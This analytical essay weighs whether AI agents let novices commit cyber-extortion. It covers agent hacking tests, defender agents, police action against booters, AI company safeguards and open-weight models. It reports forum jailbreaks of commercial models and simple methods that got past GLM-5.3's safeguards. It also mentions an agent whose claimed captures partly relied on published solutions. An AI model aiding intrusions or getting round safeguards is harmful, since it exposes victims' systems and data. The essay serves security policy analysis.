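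Agents have also taken over much of the work of a seller's help desk. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The work left for a person is mostly supervision. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the attacking agent sometimes paused during long sessions. The operator then sent a one-word message telling it to continue, but gave no tactical advice.

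Other faults were more serious. On a practice network of 15 machines, eight of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because connections dropped or tools hung. In another run, the newer Opus 4.6 seemed to have captured 19 of the network's 27 hidden tokens, but the researchers could verify only 14, because the agent had found published solutions to the challenge. No such solutions exist for a real company's network. A beginner could restart an agent that had stopped, but would find it harder to notice that a reported success was unreliable.

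### Defenders who respond

Zero Energy's ordinary protections did not stop the models for long. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports. But no security team was watching the network, a limitation of the test that Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also stresses.

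Avoiding detection seems to be improving more slowly than other abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate tasks. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Each task tests a single ability, while a real intruder has to stay hidden throughout, so the evasion rates do not show how often the model would go unnoticed in real attacks.

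Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. But the same model solved AISI's Zero Energy network in all 11 of its completed runs, even though the network followed many recommended security practices. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", and a setup mistake had made AISI's network easier than intended. So technical defences can still stop these models, but a company that follows most of the standard advice can't count on being safe.

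Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how active defense affects an attacking agent. They gave the agent an hour to capture hidden tokens on two simulated networks, first with no defender and then against other agents that strengthened the machines, looked for intruders and responded to them. The attacker ran on Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had solved RAND's challenges.

Without a defender, the attacker captured all six tokens on a network of six machines and 20 of the 30 on a network of 30. It captured none on either network when a defending agent ran on every machine, or when a single defending agent had full control of all the machines. Defending only one machine helped much less. On the smaller network, the attacker avoided the protected web server by using another with the same flaw, and still captured four tokens. On the larger network, it captured between 18 and 21.

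The researchers then used two more elaborate networks from a company that runs military and government exercises, and gave the defender a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of machines the attacker controlled fell from 16 to none. In a company network, the number fell by only 45%, and the attacker took three times as long. When a smaller model defended the company network, it noticed the attacker sooner but failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as when there was no defender.

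The defenders' complete victories are less impressive than they look. On the network of 30 machines, the winning defenders blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. A company that did this would stop its own business along with the intruder. The defenders also knew the network and had administrative passwords, which is realistic for a company's staff, but the attacker had only an hour. Most of the researchers work for security companies that could benefit from demand for AI defenders. In earlier contests that the researchers cite, agents attacked and defended at the same time, and neither side had a statistically significant advantage.

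Cost may limit how many organisations can defend themselves this way. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that AI defence would be too slow and expensive for all but the largest. But in the one-hour tests, a single Opus agent defending the whole network cost $1.31 to $2.81. A year at that rate would cost roughly $11,500 to $25,000, and perhaps far less, because much of the work was done once at the start. A medium-sized company could afford that, but a dentist's practice probably could not. Either would also need someone to deal with the agent's mistakes.

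These tests don't measure how much an attacker's skill matters against a live defender, because the agents worked alone. Good defenders raise the skill needed for intrusion if an expert could have told the agent when to slow down or hide, but they only make intrusion rarer if experts would have failed as often as beginners. Either way, an attacker with no particular target in mind can look for a company where nobody is watching the network. The low-skilled FortiGate attacker usually moved on when a target resisted, and still got deep into several networks.

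### The upkeep of a criminal business

Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, and studied messages from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that much of the work behind these services was routine administration, much like maintaining a lawful company's computers. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, lists the tasks of keeping customers happy, avoiding the police, reacting when hosting companies ban the service, and often enforcing the service's own rules. The tedium led to burnout, and some suppliers withdrew their services.

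This is good evidence that upkeep limits criminal businesses, but weaker evidence about whether a novice can complete an intrusion. Suppliers with many customers do most of the upkeep, while someone attacking one company may need only a server or two for a few days. Collier and colleagues also describe much of the work as low-skilled, so it requires patience more than expertise. They add that once suppliers have built shared infrastructure and rented it out, the customers "require no technical skill whatsoever".

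An agent doesn't get bored, and running servers is close to what coding agents already do for lawful users. But up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues had found no market for AI services that set up servers, managed networks of hijacked computers or cashed out the proceeds. If the tools had been working well, the researchers would have expected such a market by then, or at least shared guides.

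Agents will probably take over routine upkeep, such as restarting a server, sooner than upkeep that involves an opponent, such as finding a new hosting company after a ban. Hosting companies learn from each attempt and change what they look for. This delay would leave large criminal services with some of their old problems, but would hardly affect someone who wants to rob one business.

### Negotiation and cash-out

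Agents can already do some of the negotiating, as one did in attacks on 17 organisations in 2025. A beginner who writes badly or doesn't speak the victim's language could therefore use one to make a convincing first approach.

The victim may still refuse to pay, as happened to up to 39 LockBit affiliates. Experienced criminals also fail to get paid, so a newcomer's lack of skill may matter less at this step than whom he attacks and whether he reaches the victim's backups.

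Cash-out is harder to assess. It dominated sales on the anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, which could mean that criminals found it the hardest step or that it was the easiest to buy. Most of the cash-out sales were of stolen card details, which don't help someone cash out a ransom paid in cryptocurrency.

LockBit's records don't settle the question either, because they end when the victim pays the ransom and don't show how many affiliates could spend it without the police tracing them. The three Japanese boys who sold fraudulent phone subscriptions show that inexperienced people can at least find buyers, though the boys were arrested.

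Posts on criminal forums suggest that making money remains difficult even for people who have working software. Hughes and colleagues describe a typical thread from 2026 in which members mentioned doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. They conclude that AI coding help has become a baseline that everyone has rather than a way to multiply profits. But many of these people were selling software or running small frauds in competition with hundreds of others offering the same thing, whereas an extortionist who controls the only copy of a company's accounts has no such competition.

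Published tests of agents generally end when the agent captures a token or takes control of a network. None of the tests in this account included money laundering, so agents may be good at it even though these tests don't show it. They could, for example, explain how payment services work or manage many small transactions. They could not easily replace an accomplice with a bank account, and a beginner would have trouble telling good advice from bad before being arrested.

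### Avoiding arrest

Using an agent may make an attacker easier to catch. Police could monitor users through a commercial chatbot or agent, as Hughes and colleagues point out and some forum members recognise. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer would avoid that monitoring, but it could still expose him by mistake, like the agent that shared its operator's home folder on the internet.

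How much the difficulty of avoiding arrest deters people depends on whether they think about it beforehand. A professional who expects to attack for years has to avoid arrest every time, while an angry former employee may be planning only one attack. Another commenter on Schneier's blog similarly noted that some murderers don't care whether they get away with it. Attackers who feel the same way can skip this step, and the police can investigate only after the damage has been done.

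### How much the remaining obstacles matter

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose an attacker without an agent has a 5% chance of completing the technical work. If he does, he has a 20% chance of evading the defenders, and if he manages that too, a 50% chance of getting paid. His overall chance of success is 5% × 20% × 50%, or 0.5%.

Now suppose an agent raises his chance at the technical work to 80% and changes nothing else. His overall chance becomes 80% × 20% × 50%, or 8%, which is 16 times what it was before. The other obstacles would limit him to 10% even with a perfect agent, but they don't reduce the sixteenfold increase.

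Newcomers may be much worse than he is at the steps the agent doesn't help with. If they have a 5% chance of evading the defenders and a 20% chance of being paid, their overall chance with the same agent is 80% × 5% × 20%, or 0.8%. At that rate, 1,000 newcomers attacking once each would be expected to succeed eight times, the same number as 100 attackers like him.

People who agree about how good agents are at breaking in can still disagree about whether novices will become successful extortionists. Those who think novices will be nearly as good as professionals at evasion and getting paid should expect many more of them to succeed, while those who think novices will be hopeless at both should expect most to fail. Tests of agents alone cannot settle the disagreement, because the outcome depends on what people do without the agent's help.

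Persistence would help both groups. A newcomer with a 0.8% chance of payment per attack would have about a 33% chance of at least one payment after 50 attacks, if the attacks were independent. With an agent, trying that often takes little effort. But the attacks would not be independent, because someone who keeps making the same mistake will keep failing. The police might also catch him before the fiftieth attempt.

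The agent's effect also depends on the starting figure of 5%. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is described as sophisticated, and argue that incentives lead people to misrepresent very ordinary events in this way. For instance, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker seems highly skilled. If the technical work was always easier than such reports suggest, and attackers already had a 40% chance of completing it, the same agent would only double their success, from 4% to 8%. This is much the same as the argument that, because of ready-made scripts, intrusion already required little skill.

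The calculation also assumes that the agent has no effect on the later steps, which is probably wrong. The agent might work quickly enough to finish before anyone reacts, or it might set off alarms that a careful person would have avoided. If those alarms halved the experienced attacker's chance of evading the defenders, his overall chance of success would be 4%, still eight times what it was without the agent.

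### Damage without payment

An attacker who never gets paid can still do a lot of harm. In the same invented example, newcomers with an agent complete the technical work and evade the defenders in 4% of attacks (80% × 5%), but get paid in only 0.8%. For every newcomer who collects a ransom, four others reach the victim's data and earn nothing. Without the agent, newcomers would reach the data in only 0.25% of attacks.

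Some of the four might give up quietly, but others might publish what they had stolen, or delete it out of spite or by accident. If the difficulty of cashing out stops newcomers, it protects victims' money more than their files. Failure might eventually discourage newcomers, but a beginner may attack several victims before learning that the money isn't coming.

Schneier seems to worry most about attackers who want only to cause damage, and they can skip negotiation and cash-out. They still have to get past the defenders and, if they care about getting caught, evade the police. Even an attacker who wants money can make payment pointless, as happened in the first JADEPUFFER attack when the agent lost the only decryption key.

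## Whether arrests, account bans and safeguards can raise the floor again

Police could arrest Blackhole's author and damage LockBit's reputation among criminals. They have no reason to arrest an AI company's staff, but the company can close a criminal's account without waiting for a court. If the criminal runs his agent on an open-weight model, there may be nobody who can cut off his access.

Researchers have measured the effect of police action most thoroughly for booters, websites that knock others offline for a fee. Booters are an extreme example of a service that replaces skill, since a customer pays perhaps $10 to $20 a month and only has to choose a victim. However, their attacks aren't intrusions, because nobody enters the victim's computer.

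### How long police action against booters worked

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks using five years of victim records from decoy machines that booters tried to use in their attacks, and the running totals that many booters displayed on their websites. They then looked for weeks with far fewer attacks than expected from the long-term trend and the time of year. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used much the same method to evaluate a larger police campaign that began in December 2022. The last column of the table converts each fall in attacks into the number of weeks' worth prevented.

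| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | about 4 |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | less than 1 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | about 3 |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | at most 6 weeks | about 1 to 2½ |
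| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | little or none | | |

The longest effect came when HackForums, a large English-language site, chose to remove its booter section and ban booter adverts after its owner had spoken to an FBI agent by phone. The ban did not remove the booters' own websites, but customers could no longer easily find and compare them. When police took down Webstresser, the biggest booter of its time, the market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

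Vu and colleagues treat the figure for December 2022 as an upper limit on the effect of the police action, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Of the 48 booters that police took down that month, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police took down in May 2023 came back, typically in less than two days.

Their customers were slower to return. The revived sites received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, although most had kept almost the same name. But the number of attacks recovered, perhaps because new booters opened or because people switched to other services and methods. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures. The police probably put off many casual customers without reducing the number of attacks for long. If restrictions on AI agents work the same way, they could keep many beginners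 out and still have little effect on how much harm attackers do.

Warnings may have deterred would-be customers better than seizures did. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The increase in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues infer that new customers had been driving the growth and that the adverts discouraged them. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

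That is only one campaign in one country, and it corrected many customers' mistaken belief that booters were more or less legal. Few people who ask an agent to help them rob a company can believe that this is legal. A warning might have more effect on a teenager who is experimenting out of curiosity.

The agency also ran fake booters, which drew about 7,000 visits in two months and told visitors that they had broken or were about to break the law. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that the larger purpose was to make customers suspect that any booter might belong to the police. The same tactic could work against people who resell access to AI models on criminal forums, where buyers already struggle to tell real offers from scams, but it would not affect anyone who subscribes to an agent directly.

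### AI companies as a point of control

AI companies can intervene earlier than the police usually can, because they handle each request as it arrives. The accounts that Guru and colleagues studied suggest that a ban can come after the model has given a lot of help, so banning accounts makes poor use of that advantage.

Anthropic has since added software to its most capable models that checks requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk, and blocks it immediately. Screening requests is difficult because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. For example, a company testing its own network and a thief both need to know whether a weakness is exploitable.

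For such requests, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals continue their work once they have shown who they are. The company no longer has to guess a user's intentions from the wording of a request alone, and it can be stricter with everyone else. This is most likely to hurt small-business owners who want to check their own systems but have no security credentials. They often run the neglected servers that beginners attack.

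The best outside evidence that safeguards work comes from people trying to get round them. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had some early success but became frustrated after late 2024, when working methods were harder to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. By the first half of 2026 the methods had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' efforts were succeeding. They conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold beginners back, but not enough to stop a determined attacker. Their conclusion deserves some weight because they are otherwise critical of the AI industry.

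They also propose measuring the effect by tracking what some forum members charge for content that mainstream models refuse to produce. These prices would show how difficult the safeguards are to get past. A rising price would be more convincing than complaints, which may come mostly from people who gave up quickly.

Whether a week is a short time depends on the attacker. Someone running a criminal business needs access every day and would have to keep finding new methods. Someone who wants to attack one former employer needs a method to work only once, perhaps for a few hours, but would still need contacts or persistence to find it before it stopped working. Safeguards therefore put a different obstacle in place of some of the skill that agents have made unnecessary. RAND's trial showed that some people keep trying after the first refusal.

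Safeguards are also less effective against work that looks innocent. A request to build a customer database, for example, looks the same whoever sends it. An AI company may therefore hinder the break-in while helping with the upkeep that Hughes and colleagues consider the greater burden.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

In 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it can build complete, working exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview can. In simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same methods never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

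The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if its own restrictions look worthwhile. But they also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open models.

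According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai says it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also delayed releasing the weights, the files people need to run the model themselves. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

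Both companies could be right. Z.ai can screen and monitor requests on its own service, but a person who downloads the model doesn't have to run those checks. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the model's training, which AISI says users can often reverse easily. The developer also can't ban a user or withdraw the model once copies are circulating.

Price doesn't stop attackers either. AISI estimated that a long attack on a practice network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek, compared with about $85 for two Claude models. These estimates use the developers' prices for access through their own services. Running a large model privately requires powerful hardware.

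Many users of open models will rent computers from a hosting company, which can close their accounts. Police can approach that company, but a banned customer can take an identical copy of the model to another host. Booters that returned under a new web address lost most of their visitors. A criminal who runs an agent for his own use doesn't depend on visitors, so moving it would not set him back in that way.

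### What a delay of six months is worth

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the open model GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier in cyber ability. A few months before, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has started growing again.

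A newer estimate is much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. But he measured general ability, for which Epoch AI also found a shorter lag, averaging four months since January 2026. His figure may therefore understate how long criminals have to wait for an open model with the same cyber skills.

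Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, in February 2026. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate cyber tasks. Even perfect safeguards on Claude would therefore have kept that level of ability from the public for only about four months. But on AISI's practice networks, where an agent has to complete a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

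The same reasoning suggests that an open model could solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, by around mid-2027, though this is a rough guess. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

Defenders with access to the best models may stay six months ahead indefinitely, but this lead only helps owners who use the time to fix their systems. If an open model can already exploit a flaw in a neglected server, the existence of a better model does not protect it.

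Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the restriction, Fasano and colleagues reported that an open model had similar abilities. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models left little point in arguing over access to Mythos. He was right that restrictions could not last, but a delay of a few months is worth having when defenders find that many flaws during it, and each new closed model offers another.

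### Whether criminals have switched to open models

Criminals would have little reason to put up with safeguards if they could easily do without commercial models. But they appear to have preferred commercial models, which they found more useful, up to July 2026, when the forum researchers' data end. Forum members said that DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than American ones, and the man Unit 42 studied used a DeepSeek model for his unsuccessful agent.

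Those data end before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's study of banned accounts covers only people who used Claude. So there is good evidence that safeguards mattered when open models were clearly worse, but very little evidence about what criminals have done since.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, repeats an argument he had made a few weeks earlier. He argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and had been available for over a month, but there was little public evidence that its release had changed much. He concluded that releasing such a model speeds up existing trends and does not cause a sudden change.

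A month is too short to settle this, because victims may take longer to discover or report a break-in. Soon after Lambert made the argument, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people named the period "Black October". He wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. Defenders looking for flaws would also produce such a wave of disclosures, so it doesn't prove him wrong, but it does give software makers and their customers far more to fix.

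### Patching faster than an agent can attack

Fixing vulnerable systems works against attackers whichever model they use, and it repeatedly stopped the low-skilled FortiGate attacker. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals don't need newly discovered flaws because years-old ones still work. If owners fixed the old flaws, a beginner would need an agent that could find new ones.

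Automatic updates probably had a similar effect on exploit kits, which mostly relied on flaws that had been public for months. An agent can now exploit a flaw much sooner. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. People with automatic updates would still have been vulnerable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the number of Firefox users at over 200 million.

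Researchers ran that test, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. The cost is also more than twice the median rent of an exploit kit. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to put the exploit on a website and get people to visit it, much as customers of exploit kits did. But the result means that automatic updates will protect people less unless developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, because updates used to protect people when criminals were slow to use published flaws.

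Company systems are harder to update than browsers. One developer can update millions of browsers overnight, but a company may have to test an update first or shut down a service to install it. Some of its equipment may be too old to receive updates at all. Verizon's data suggest that organisations have been getting slower at installing updates. CyberScoop reports that the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, listed slow patching and outdated systems among the weaknesses that AI will be especially good at exploiting.

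Defenders have used AI to find thousands of vulnerabilities. This head start helps organisations that install fixes quickly, but it could put slower ones at greater risk. Each published fix may show an agent where to look for the flaw in systems that have not installed it, and companies that were already behind have more fixes to install.

Patching also can't help where the weakness is a password, as it was in the firewalls that the FortiGate attacker entered. Stricter default settings could help, as they seem to have done with Java. Firewall makers could, for example, block internet access to the login page until the owner sets up a second login check. That would protect owners who never read security warnings and stop both experts and beginners from getting in this way.

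How much these measures raise the skill needed for intrusion depends on how capable the agents become. Patching old flaws works well against an agent that can exploit only old flaws, but less well against models like those that solved Zero Energy.

### Cutting off the money

Action against payments doesn't depend on the AI supplier either. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the booters' revenue fell. At vDOS, one of the largest, Collier and colleagues note that only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Losing most of these customers over a modest inconvenience fits the idea that people who buy attacks because it is easy will give up when it gets harder. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

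Ransomware victims already pay in cryptocurrency, so there are no PayPal payments to block. The comparable measure would be to make cryptocurrency harder to convert into ordinary money, for example by requiring exchanges to check where it came from. Stricter checks should hurt a beginner with an agent more than an established gang, because the gang can pay a professional launderer and the beginner may not know one. This prediction is based on how booter customers behaved, not on measurements of extortionists.
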